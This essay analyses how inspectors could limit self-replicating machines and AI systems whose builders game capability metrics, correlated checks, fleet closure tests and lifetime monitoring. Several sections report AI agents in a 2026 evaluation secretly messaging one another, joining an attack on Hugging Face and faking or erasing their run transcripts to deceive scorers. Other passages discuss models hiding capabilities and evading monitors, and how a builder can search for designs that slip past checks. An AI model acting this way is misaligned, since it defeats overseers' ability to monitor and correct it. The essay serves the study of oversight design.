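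Machines can also pass on features that are not in their blueprints. Freitas and Merkle cite a remark by the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a robot arm with a construction error might build arms that tend to have the same error. The new arms would inherit the error, but the length of the blueprint would not change.

Freitas and Merkle list many design features instead of giving a score. Several could serve as pass-or-fail checks, including a "fertility test" of whether a machine's offspring can make further copies. Three others are whether the machine can learn from its environment, whether its blueprints can grow, and whether it can exchange them with other kinds of machine. They consider a replicator less safe if any of these three is true.

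This list would catch the robot with the camera, but a builder can prepare for each item. A product with fixed software and an empty memory slot can't learn on the day of the inspection, and a failed fertility test shows only that the offspring made no copies from the parts they were given.

### One change that lowers every score

Adams and Lipson point out that Chirikjian's measure depends on knowing how a machine works inside, while theirs ignores its internal workings. A trick that defeats one measure might therefore fail against the other.

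The robot built from ten modules defeats all of these metrics. Its degree of self-replication is 10 instead of 1,000, and its instructions are much shorter because they list ten assembly steps instead of a thousand. In a test yard with no modules it makes no copies, so inspectors see no self-replication and its offspring fail the fertility test. Yet it is the same machine as before, and it can copy itself in ten steps at a site with a shelf of modules.

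None of the measures accounts for the supply of parts. Hall's block-fed nanofactory got a low score because someone else had already done the difficult work of making the blocks. Inspectors would therefore gain much more from a list of every part the product needs to copy itself, including who can make each part and who can buy it, than from another way of counting complexity.

### Independence and shared failure

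Suppose each of five checks misses 10% of bad designs. If the misses are independent, the probability that a bad design passes all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose 2% of bad designs have some feature, such as reliance on ready-made modules, that defeats all five. The combined miss rate is then about 2%, which is 2,000 times higher. Adding five more checks with the same weakness would leave it at about 2%.

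Inspectors who evaluated their checks one at a time would not notice that the checks miss the same designs, because each check would still miss 10%. They would have to put the same bad designs through all five checks and count the joint failures. If the joint miss rate is 2%, a sample of only 150 designs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one get past every check. But the sample has to resemble what the builder will submit, and a skilled builder may submit something the inspectors have never thought of.

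Even independent checks are much less useful against a builder that can search for designs that pass them. A bad design picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five checks. But a builder that generates 100,000 bad designs and runs the checks itself has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and with a million designs it is almost certain to find one. It then submits only that design, so all five checks fail together on what inspectors see. If the checks also share the 2% weakness, the builder needs only 35 designs for an even chance of finding one that passes.

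Extra checks make it take longer to find a bad design that passes. If each of 11 independent checks wrongly passes one bad design in ten, a builder that tries a billion bad designs at random has about a 1% chance of getting any of them past all 11. But a builder that understands the checks would begin with the designs most likely to exploit a shared weakness.

Secret checks help more, because a builder cannot select designs that pass a test it cannot run. If two of the five checks are secret and independent of the rest, a bad design that has survived the builder's search has a 1 in 100 chance of passing both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends private benchmarks for a similar reason, to make an index of AI capability harder to game. But secrecy weakens over time, since every approval or refusal gives the builder some information about the hidden checks. Even a builder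 that learns nothing from these decisions will get a bad design through after about 100 attempts on average, if it can resubmit without limit.

### Evidence from reward models

AI researchers have tried this defence on the reward models discussed earlier, which score a language model's answers. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a set-up like Gao and colleagues' but replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of five. They also made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. One of their methods gave each answer the lowest of its five scores, which is similar to requiring every inspector to approve. When the language model produced many answers and kept the best, conservative methods like this almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the true score by up to 70%. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles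 reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

In the same year, *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, compared ensembles of reward models that had separate initial training with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Both did better than a single reward model, and the first kind did best. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. For example, they could all overrate answers written as lists, so the language model learned to write lists.

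More recent work suggests that better AI inspectors may be less independent of one another. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. Having five AI systems examine a blueprint may therefore provide much less assurance than five independent checks. Weighing the product, running it and tracing its suppliers would probably be a better use of the same effort, since flaws in one set of training data can't make all three checks fail.

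### Loops in the ranking

Inspectors who have several scores need a rule for deciding which of two machines is lower. Requiring a product to score lower on most of the metrics sounds reasonable, but it can allow machines to build each other in a circle. Take these three:

| Machine | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

B scores lower than A on metrics 1 and 2, so A may build B. C scores lower than B on metrics 1 and 3, so B may build C. A scores lower than C on metrics 2 and 3, so C may build A. The lineage can repeat this cycle forever, with every step approved, even if all the scores are accurate. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who found that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

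Requiring a larger majority of metrics to fall only makes the loops longer. Every metric that falls must rise again before the lineage returns to its starting point. If each product must score lower on four of five metrics, only one metric can rise at each step, so a loop needs at least five machines. Five are enough if each step lowers four scores by one point and returns the fifth to the top score.

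Requiring a product to score lower than its maker on every metric rules out loops, because the score on metric 1 falls at every step and the lineage can never return to a machine it has already built. Adding a metric can't make this rule more permissive, whereas under majority voting or averaging, adding a badly chosen metric can allow a product that would otherwise have been rejected. The scheme still needs a minimum drop on at least one metric, for the same reasons as with a single score.

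Requiring a product to score lower than its builder on every metric blocks many harmless products. If scores on five metrics were independent and random, a product would score lower than its builder on most of them half the time, but on all five only 3% of the time. Measurement error also blocks acceptable products. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 10% of them, the checks together reject 41%. The rule might also stop a small, clever builder from making a large, simple crane, because the crane has a longer reach. Inspectors can avoid this by leaving out metrics like reach that have little to do with copying, but each omission lets a builder give its products ability that the checks don't measure.

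Loops of this kind exist in real manufacturing. Sitaker describes a "cyclic fabrication system", a concept from Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian, in which each process makes the tools for the next and the last makes the tools for the first. In one of their suggestions, a hard polyurethane cutter carves a wax mould. Liquid resin poured into the mould sets into another hard part, which can cut more wax.

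No consistent ranking lets a cutter carve a mould and the mould then make a cutter. If the cutter ranks above the mould, the mould may not make a cutter. But a wax mould can do nothing on its own, so a scheme would probably place it below the floor and not count it as a machine. The cutter may then make any number of moulds, and nobody inspects what comes out of them. To close this gap, the scheme would have to treat whatever comes out of a mould as a product of the machine that carved the mould.

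Robots can also replicate by modifying other machines, without any robot building its own type. Adams and Lipson imagine a robot of type A that can build type B but not type A. It can also convert a B into a C, and a C can convert a B into an A. The original A builds two Bs and converts one into a C, which then converts the other into a second A. A rule about building therefore has to cover modification as well, and count the modified machine as a new product.

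### US export limits on AI chips

The United States has spent several years limiting a product by numerical measures while a skilled manufacturer designs around them. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced controls on advanced computing chips, aimed mainly at China. The controls covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). They also set a processing performance threshold of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

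A chip had to reach both limits before the controls applied, so a manufacturer could avoid them by staying under one. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lowered the data rate. Its A800 for the Chinese market computed as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around this one parameter.

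In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data rate, kept the performance threshold, and added a threshold for *performance density*, which is performance divided by chip area. A chip was now restricted if it exceeded either threshold. In the terms of the lower-level rule, the Bureau moved from requiring "lower on at least one metric" to requiring "lower on every metric".

The new measure, performance density, was a response to another possible workaround. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that buyers could have replaced one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. Halving a chip halves its performance but doesn't change its performance density, so density can catch smaller chips that the old threshold would have missed. The same problem arises when several low-scoring machines can do the work of one high-scoring machine.

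Nvidia then designed the H20. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower limits in the 2023 rule covered chips with performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6, or performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2. The H20 had performance of 2,368 and density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the performance threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second. It also had faster memory than Nvidia's restricted H100. The rule did not limit memory speed, which matters a great deal for running large language models.

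The US government started requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to grant them a few months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security also kept revising the rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for these chips in February 2025, a month after the previous change. In January 2026 the Bureau said it would consider some sales of stronger chips to China case by case, and this time it limited memory bandwidth as well as performance.

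Adding metrics did make a difference, since the H20 was a much slower processor than the A800. But each new metric came after manufacturers had found the gap, and the first correction took a year. That delay may be tolerable for chips because they don't replicate, but machines that copied themselves every month could number in the thousands within a year.

The chip rules are also an easy case in some respects. Nvidia published its specifications and sold its products openly, and the regulators could measure performance and area without worrying that a chip would run slower in tests than in normal use.

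### Training compute and loss

AI models can behave deceptively, and regulators who want to rank them have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. Caputo (2025) says in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume that models become more capable by being bigger and training on more data. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better software also weakens the link between training computation and capability, because developers then need less computation to reach the same capability.

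Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A threshold of 10²⁶, which California's SB 53 uses, would miss strong models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Compute is still informative, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a builder that finds a more efficient design can make a more capable product while scoring lower on this metric.

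OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a metric closer to what a model has learned. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

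Kaplan replied that loss doesn't measure whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of an index based on many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
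| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If level were measured by loss, GPT-4.5 would rank above o3 and could build it under the lower-level rule, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the capability index. Requiring the product to rank lower on both metrics would prevent this, but it would also prevent o3 from building GPT-4.5, which ranks below o3 only on the index. Here, the second metric corrects a known weakness in the first but causes some extra refusals.

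Checking several metrics helps much less if the developer wants its model to look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how easily a developer could make the loss look worse. Loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the text that actually comes next. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice this trick but worry about subtler ones. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, says he also expects such changes to cost a developer almost nothing.

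Scores can be hard to compare even when no one is gaming them. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a limit on loss per piece would affect Anthropic sooner. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

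Kaplan would add three measures to loss: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much the model speeds up AI research. The second also helps check the other scores, because a model that can't evade monitoring is less likely to be hiding its ability elsewhere. But a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that too, and could then lower both its capability and evasion scores by the same means.

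Larsen and colleagues would therefore have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had suppressed. For a physical product, the equivalent would be to install better software and supply every part it might use before measuring what it can build. The inspectors would then choose the test conditions instead of the builder. This would expose both the robot with the hidden welding routine and the one that needs ten modules, provided that the inspectors think of the right software and parts.

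## Should the whole fleet be assessed instead of each machine?

Even if inspectors give a product better software and every part it might use, they are still testing one machine at a time. Suppose a builder at level 100 submits three types of machine, each with a score of 40. Type A shapes metal, type B winds motors and type C makes circuit boards. Type A is built from motors and boards, type B from metal and boards, and type C from metal and motors. No machine can make another on its own, but any two types can make the third. The scores are accurate and the builder has hidden nothing, so inspectors who assess each type separately will approve all three.

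If two machines take a month to make another, a fleet of three machines, one of each type, grows to 4 after a month, 6 after two months, 9 after three, 316 after a year and about 41,000 after two years. A wider margin would not prevent this growth, because the builder could divide the same work among more types with lower scores.

Whether the lower-level rule forbids the new machines depends on how inspectors score a team. If they add up the scores, an A and a B at 40 each have a combined level of 80 and may build a C at 40, even if the limit is half the builder's level. If they use the highest score, the pair has a level of 40 and may not build another machine at 40. This is safer, because every product ranks below its highest-ranked maker and lineages still have to end. But someone would have to enforce it after the machines had gone into use, and the reason for approving only low-level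 products was that they could not copy themselves even if nobody was watching.

Xenobots, small clumps of living frog cells, provide a biological example. They reproduce by pushing loose cells into piles, and a large enough pile develops into a new xenobot. Solar Daily describes a simulated swarm of nine in which two members together built a pile large enough to become a new xenobot. Working alone, neither built a pile larger than 51% of the required size.

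A *fleet* is a set of machines that could work together. Assessing a fleet means treating it as one machine and asking what it can build. *Primordial Evolution in the Finitary Process Soup* (2007), a study of simple simulated machines, takes this approach to a loop in which A helps make B, B helps make C and C helps make A, treating the loop as a single self-replicating "meta-machine".

### Sets of machines and their seeds

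Generation theory, the source of generation rank, originally applied to one machine at a time. Menezes and Kabamba use a function *G* that takes one machine and a list of resources and returns what the machine makes from them. None of A, B and C can make a machine on its own, so each has rank 0, the same as a drill.

In *A New Solution to the Optimal Seeding Problem* (2018), Gitik uses sets instead:

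*G*: 2ᴹ × 2ᴿ → 2ᴹ

Here 2ᴹ is the set of all subsets of the machines *M*, and 2ᴿ is the set of all subsets of the resources *R*. A team can also make several machines at once. A set of machines *M*₀ is self-replicating if *G*(*M*₀, *R*₀) = *M*₀ for some resources *R*₀, and the three types together form such a set.

Gitik doesn't allow a finished machine to be a resource for making itself, so a colony that only unpacks crates of robots is not self-replicating. But she does allow a colony to cannibalise machines that have done their job, so an inspector who lists only the materials in the warehouse would miss the motors inside the machines.

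In the example, the whole fleet can grow from any two types. An A and a B make a C, which then helps the A to make another B and the B to make another A. Confiscating every C would therefore only delay the fleet's growth. To stop it, inspectors would have to remove two of the three types completely.

Gitik finds seeds by drawing a graph with a point for every subset of machines. An arrow runs from one subset to another if the first can make the second, and a subset is a seed if a path leads from it to the whole colony. With 20 types of machine, the graph has 1,048,576 points. She also assumes that *G* is known for every pairing of a subset of machines with a subset of resources, which means about 1.1 trillion pairings for 20 machines and 20 resources. An engineer planning a small colony can perhaps manage this, but inspectors need a faster method.

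### A closure test

Research on the origin of life offers a faster method. An *autocatalytic set* is a network of chemical reactions that can make all its own molecules from a supply of simple ones, including the catalysts, which speed up reactions without being used up. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, gives a procedure for finding such sets. If manufacturing steps take the place of reactions and machines take the place of catalysts, much of it carries over to fleets. Nobody seems to have applied it to the lower-level rule, but an adapted version could work like this:

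1. List the inputs that the fleet can obtain and the types of machine it contains.
2. Add everything that these machines can make from these inputs, including new types of machine. Then add everything that the longer list makes possible, and continue until nothing new appears.
3. Cross off every type of machine that nothing on the list can make.
4. Start again from the inputs and the remaining types, and repeat until a round crosses off nothing.

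If any types remain, they can rebuild one another indefinitely, so the fleet fails the test. If none remain, the fleet neither contains nor can build a group of machines that can copy itself. The second step would detect Hall's gas-fed nanofactory, which cannot copy itself but can build a machine that can.

Suppose the fleet consists of A, B, C and a drill that none of them can make, and that it can buy steel, copper wire and computer chips. The first round crosses off the drill and the second crosses off nothing, so A, B and C remain and the fleet fails. If the fleet could not buy chips, no machine could make circuit boards, and the first round would also cross off A and B. No machine would then be left to make a C, so the second round would cross off C and the fleet would pass.

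With 20 types, this takes at most 20 rounds, because every round before the last crosses off at least one type. There is no need to check the million subsets separately, because two groups that can each copy themselves can still do so when combined. This means a single largest self-copying group contains all the others, and if it is empty, no group can copy itself. In Hordijk's chemical version, the running time grows at worst in proportion to the number of molecule types times the cube of the number of reactions, so a computer can handle quite large networks.

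A chemical reaction can happen slowly without its catalyst, so an autocatalytic set can start before its first catalyst has formed by chance. Robots don't assemble themselves by chance, but a fleet under inspection already exists. It is closer to a pseudo-RAF, which *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* (Hordijk, Smith and Steel, 2015) describes as a set that can sustain itself once it is running, even if it could never have started from the inputs alone. Pseudo-RAFs are of little direct interest for the origin of life, but an inspector should look for them. They are also easier to find, because the search time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

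### Numbers, wear and harder questions

The closure test tracks types of machine, not their numbers. *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?* (2026) makes the same point about the chemical definition. A fleet might be able to make every type of machine it contains and still shrink because its machines wear out too quickly.

*Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) relates the two questions. A group can grow in number if its steps can run at positive rates *v* such that *Sv* > 0, where each column of the matrix *S* gives the net change in every type from one step. In the example, each new machine takes up two others for one build. If a machine lasts *L* builds and all three types are made at the same rate *v*, each type grows at *v*(1 − 2/*L*). The fleet therefore grows if its machines last more than two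 builds, and only replaces itself if they last exactly two.

Golnik and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an autocatalytic set also satisfies the condition for growth. The proof assumes that catalysts don't wear out, so it doesn't cover machines that do. But inspectors should be reluctant to pass a fleet on the grounds that its machines are short-lived, since a capable builder could make the next batch more durable.

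Other questions an inspector might ask are much harder to answer. In *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012), Steel, Hordijk and Smith proved that finding the smallest autocatalytic set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case and most computer scientists expect that none exists. For a fleet, the smallest self-copying group matters because it may be the easiest to smuggle out. *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (2013) shows that deciding whether a set can get started with at most *k* reactions running before their catalysts exist is also NP-hard. The nearest equivalent for a fleet is deciding whether someone could start it by making at most *k* machines by hand.

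Inspectors also cannot expect to list every minimal self-copying group and break each one up. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) proves that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with network size, and Hordijk and colleagues found strong statistical evidence of millions of them in one standard model.

The smallest self-sustaining set is easier to find when parts are purchased. According to *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (2018), it can be found efficiently if every reaction uses only molecules from the outside supply. Robots that snap together bought modules are in the same situation.

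Guard machines that stop other machines from working make a fleet harder to assess. The chemical equivalent is a molecule that blocks a reaction, and finding an autocatalytic set that isn't blocked is NP-hard in general. Hordijk and colleagues show that the problem remains manageable if there are only a few kinds of blocking molecule. An inspector who wants to count the effect of guards in the closure test would therefore do well to allow only a few types.

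Inspectors can still reject a fleet, because the basic test is fast. But these results make it difficult to work out the smallest change that would make a rejected fleet acceptable, and the builder may be better at that than the inspectors.

### What the inspectors have to know

The test depends on the inspectors knowing what each machine can make, alone and with others. This is the obvious weakness for a capable builder to exploit. If the inspectors don't realise that A and C can make motors by an unusual route, they will omit that step and may pass a fleet that can copy itself.

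Adding a step to the list can only enlarge the self-copying group, so the inspectors can err on the safe side by including every step they cannot rule out. A fleet that passes will still pass if some of those steps turn out to be impossible. However, they will also reject some harmless fleets.

Assessors can also test how close a fleet is to copying itself by adding an item it cannot make to its list of inputs and repeating the test. With 20 such items, testing each one alone takes 20 runs and testing every pair takes another 190. A fleet that still cannot copy itself in any of the 210 runs is much safer than one that could do so with a single extra item, although the builder may know a trick that supplies three.

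Simulations of random chemical networks suggest that a fleet could change from safe to unsafe abruptly. In *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network*, Smith, Steel and Hordijk (2014) simulated networks of chain molecules up to ten units long. About half of the networks contained an autocatalytic set when each molecule catalysed an average of about 1.3 reactions, and nearly all did at 1.7. Steel and colleagues found that when autocatalytic sets first appear, small ones are unlikely to be among them. If fleets behave this way, the first self-copying group may involve many types of machine, and inspectors who checked only groups of two or three would miss it. Manufacturing steps are not random, so the exact figures don't apply to fleets.

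### Robots that assemble robots

Engineers have already designed robots for which the fleet is the natural unit to assess. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes robots made from the same blocks that they build with. Each block is an open cube about 10 centimetres across and weighs 65 grams. It attaches to its neighbours with magnets and passes power and data between them. Other modules contain a battery and controller, a joint or a gripper. The blocks and modules together form a robot that moves like an inchworm and carries one block at a time.

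The robot can use the modules to build a structure, another robot like itself, or a larger robot that carries bigger blocks. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues built the modules and the small robot, but the larger robots are still concept drawings. They calculated how long different swarms would take to build a solid cube. For a single small robot, doubling the length of the cube's sides multiplies the time by 16. The multiplier falls to 8 for a swarm that makes more robots for bigger jobs, and to 4 for one that also makes larger robots.

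This design is awkward for the lower-level rule because it "challenges the convention that larger constructions need larger machines to build them". If level depended on size or lifting capacity, a small robot could build a higher-level one block by block. Inspecting a single robot would also reveal little, since a central computer sets how many robots to make and assigns each one its next task. A fleet assessment has to include that computer and the station that supplies the blocks.

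The robots cannot make their own modules. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, the roboticist Hod Lipson says runaway replication isn't a concern while people have to make the parts, but could become one if robots learned to make parts from materials other robots had collected. In the closure test, the same robots fail if the list of inputs includes modules and pass if it includes only raw materials. One new machine that made modules could turn that pass into a fail without any change to the robots.

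Such a machine might arrive gradually. Freitas and Merkle list about a dozen early proposals for replicators made of identical modules, and only one included making the modules from simpler parts. But they also describe a plan by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel to start with a robot that assembles itself from a few complex parts, then repeatedly double the number of parts and halve the complexity of each, until the robot could build itself from the simplest components. Each stage would look like a small extension of one that inspectors had already approved.

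### Agents that did not stay separate

An owner's promise to keep machines apart may not be a good enough reason to assess them separately. The closest evidence comes from software. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate through a shared software service not intended for messaging. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

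The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. According to METR, this was often because some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. They also divided the work, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Testing a single agent on its own task would have revealed little of this.

These agents were not copying themselves, and most of the agents in the evaluation never joined in. Machines that have to exchange motors and steel are also easier to keep apart than programs that exchange text. But the case is a good reason to define a fleet by which machines could reach each other rather than which are supposed to. Machines from the same builder deserve particular suspicion, because the builder could have designed them to recognise and help one another.

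### Where the fleet ends

No published standard specifies what to count as part of a fleet, and that choice can decide the result. If the builder can already copy itself, including it makes every fleet fail, even when the product is harmless. Inspectors should then test the products without the builder, which shows what they could do if it were switched off. If the builder cannot copy itself, inspectors should test it with and without the new product. If it fails only with the product, the product would be the tool it lacked to copy itself, and inspectors should refuse the product.

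The result also depends on which purchased parts the test allows as inputs. Almost any machine that can order and assemble parts will fail if the inputs include everything on sale, and almost none will fail if they include only rock and sunlight. Running the test with several lists of inputs, such as raw materials, standard components and complete modules, would be more informative. Inspectors would learn which supplies they have to control, and which they could cut off if the fleet began to multiply.

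Human labour is harder to account for. If people count as machines, the world's industry is already a fleet that can rebuild every part of itself, so any product added to it would fail the assessment. If people don't count, a builder can hire someone for the one step its machines cannot do. A reasonable compromise is to count work that people would do without knowing its purpose, such as filling an order for standard circuit boards, and exclude work that would require a knowing accomplice. This distinction would be weaker for a persuasive builder, who could recruit accomplices more easily.

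Machines with different owners can also form a fleet. Suppose one company uses a hundred As in a mine, and another uses a hundred Bs in a shipyard. Neither fleet can make a complete machine, so both pass. If the two companies merge, or one sells its old machines to the other, the combined fleet has a seed and can make all three types.

Inspectors could test all the approved machines together once instead of testing every combination that might meet, because any group that could copy itself would be part of the full set. But they would need a shared register of the machines and what each can make, and companies may regard that information as a trade secret. Approval would also depend on who applies first. If the mine already has its As, inspectors would have to refuse the shipyard's Bs, although the Bs are no more dangerous than the As.

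The alternative is to approve both fleets on condition that they stay apart. Making them from incompatible parts would not be enough, because two fleets that share no parts may still be able to build each other's machines. Smith and colleagues simulated networks with two groups of molecules, like proteins and RNA, that never combined with each other but could catalyse each other's reactions. Half of the networks contained an autocatalytic set at about 1.3 catalysed reactions per molecule when all the catalysis ran between the groups, and at about 1.25 when none of it did, so the division made hardly any difference.

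Inspectors would therefore have to keep the fleets from working on each other's machines, and repeat the test whenever the boundary moved. If a supplier starts selling ready-made circuit boards, or the mine buys one second-hand B, the earlier result no longer holds, even though every machine is still as the inspectors approved it.

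## Can monitoring over a machine's lifetime catch what inspection missed?

An approval reflects only how a machine performed on the day of the test. A single inspection will miss a product that accurately measured 70 in January but reaches 100 by the following winter, and one that hid its abilities in January but starts to use them in February.

### How a machine's level rises after approval

Learning is the hardest change to see. A robot that spends a year joining pipes gets better at it, and perhaps at joining other things, with no change to its hardware. A software update can have the same effect in seconds, on every machine of that type. Owners can add tools, and one robot can give another a working program, a set of blueprints or a spare gripper.

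Repairs are hard to regulate because every machine needs them. Suppose an owner replaces worn parts with slightly better ones, each raising the machine's level by 2%. A machine approved at level 70 reaches about 100 after 18 repairs, none of which looks like an upgrade. To notice the drift, inspectors have to compare the machine with its condition when it was approved rather than its condition before the latest repair.

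Taken literally, the lower-level rule already forbids most of this. If modifying a machine counts as building one, a machine that improves itself has built something above its own level. But the same reading would also forbid self-repair, because a machine that repairs itself has built an equal, so a practical scheme would have to exempt repairs. A robot could exploit that exemption by ordering spare parts one at a time and assembling them into a second robot. Suppliers could make this harder by requiring the worn part back before they send a new one.

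### Ways to keep watching

*Re-inspection* repeats the approval test at intervals. It measures the level properly but reveals little about the months between tests. A machine that hid an ability from the first test can also hide it from the second.

Inspectors can often check that a machine is still the one they approved by comparing its software with a stored copy, weighing it and counting its motors. This takes far less skill than judging what a machine can do, so it should still work when the builder is much more capable than the inspectors. However, it can't reveal an ability that the machine already had when they approved it.

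*Telemetry* is a continuous stream of measurements, such as a machine's power use, its movements and the parts it picks up. It covers the gaps between inspections and can expose a hidden ability once the machine uses it, because building things takes energy, materials and time. The reliability of this evidence depends heavily on who controls the sensor. A meter on the supply cable is better evidence of power use than the machine's own readings.

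An *audit trail* is a stored record that someone can examine later. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for molecular nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped draft, recommended that replicating systems generate audit trails and that designers make every replicator traceable.

A machine that keeps its own audit trail can falsify it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's findings on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents expected a scorer to look at the records of their runs, so they put a lot of work into finding ways to fake, change or erase those records. They had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. A machine should therefore send each entry immediately to a recorder it cannot alter.

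Someone also has to switch the monitoring on. In a passage Henry quotes, OpenAI said that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

Finally, designers can build a limit into the machine so that no inspector has to enforce it. The Foresight Guidelines suggest programming termination dates into devices. A robot that copies itself every month and stops after six months leaves at most 64 machines if every copy inherits the original's date, but the line can continue indefinitely if each copy starts with a fresh six months.

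### The race between copying and detection

Monitoring has to find a hidden lineage before it grows too large. Suppose one machine escapes notice and begins to copy itself. The hidden population grows by a factor *g* between inspections, and each inspection has a probability *p* of finding it. At the *n*th inspection there are *g*ⁿ machines, and the chance that this is the first inspection to find them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹*p*. Multiplying the two and adding up over all *n* gives the expected size at detection:

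*pg* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*g*)

This holds only if (1 − *p*)*g* is below 1. Otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit.

If a lineage doubles between inspections and each inspection has a 60% chance of finding it, its expected size when found is 1.2/0.2 = 6 machines. At 50%, the expected size is infinite, because inspectors find 2 machines half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on, and each possibility adds 1 to the average. Inspectors are still certain to find the lineage eventually, and usually will early on, but the rare lineages that escape for a long time make the average infinite. The chance of finding 1,024 machines or more is about 1 in 3,800 when the detection probability is 0.6 and 1 in 512 when it is 0.5. On a finite planet, an infinite average means that something other than inspection, such as a shortage of materials, will determine the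 size.

To keep the expectation finite, *p* must be above 1 − 1/*g*. The table applies this to machines that double every month.

| Time between inspections | Growth factor | Probability of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.17 | 15% |
| 2 weeks | 1.38 | 27% |
| 1 month | 2 | 50% |
| 3 months | 8 | 87.5% |
| 1 year | 4,096 | 99.98% |

Frequent, crude checks can do as well as rare, thorough ones. Annual inspection, which is normal for lifts and boilers, would be nearly useless against machines that copy themselves monthly.

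This assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding what earlier ones missed. If inspectors overlook a workshop because it is behind a false wall, they will probably overlook it next time too. If 1% of hidden lineages use a disguise that the inspectors' method never penetrates, the expected size of a hidden lineage is infinite, however well the method works on the other 99%. Inspecting again with a different method therefore helps more than repeating the same one.

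The model overstates the danger if larger populations are easier to find. Suppose each hidden machine has an independent chance *q* of revealing the lineage at each inspection. The probability of missing all *N* machines is then (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which falls so fast as *N* grows that the expected size at detection is finite for any *q* above zero. For a population that doubles between inspections, it is about 73 machines when *q* is 1% and about 720 when *q* is 0.1%.

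A capable builder can remove much of this advantage by keeping the machines together. A thousand robots in one sealed mine may be no easier to find than ten, in which case the first formula applies again. Some signs of a large population are impossible to hide, but they may come too late. Ellery cites an estimate by Freitas that runaway replication on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4°C within two years.

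Detecting a lineage also doesn't end it. If the population grows by a factor of *g* each round and inspectors find and destroy each machine with probability *q*, the population shrinks on average only if *g*(1 − *q*) is below 1. If it doubles each round, they must destroy more than half of the hidden machines every time. An inspector with a 1% chance of spotting each machine will learn fairly soon that there is a problem, but destroying the machines found won't stop the growth.

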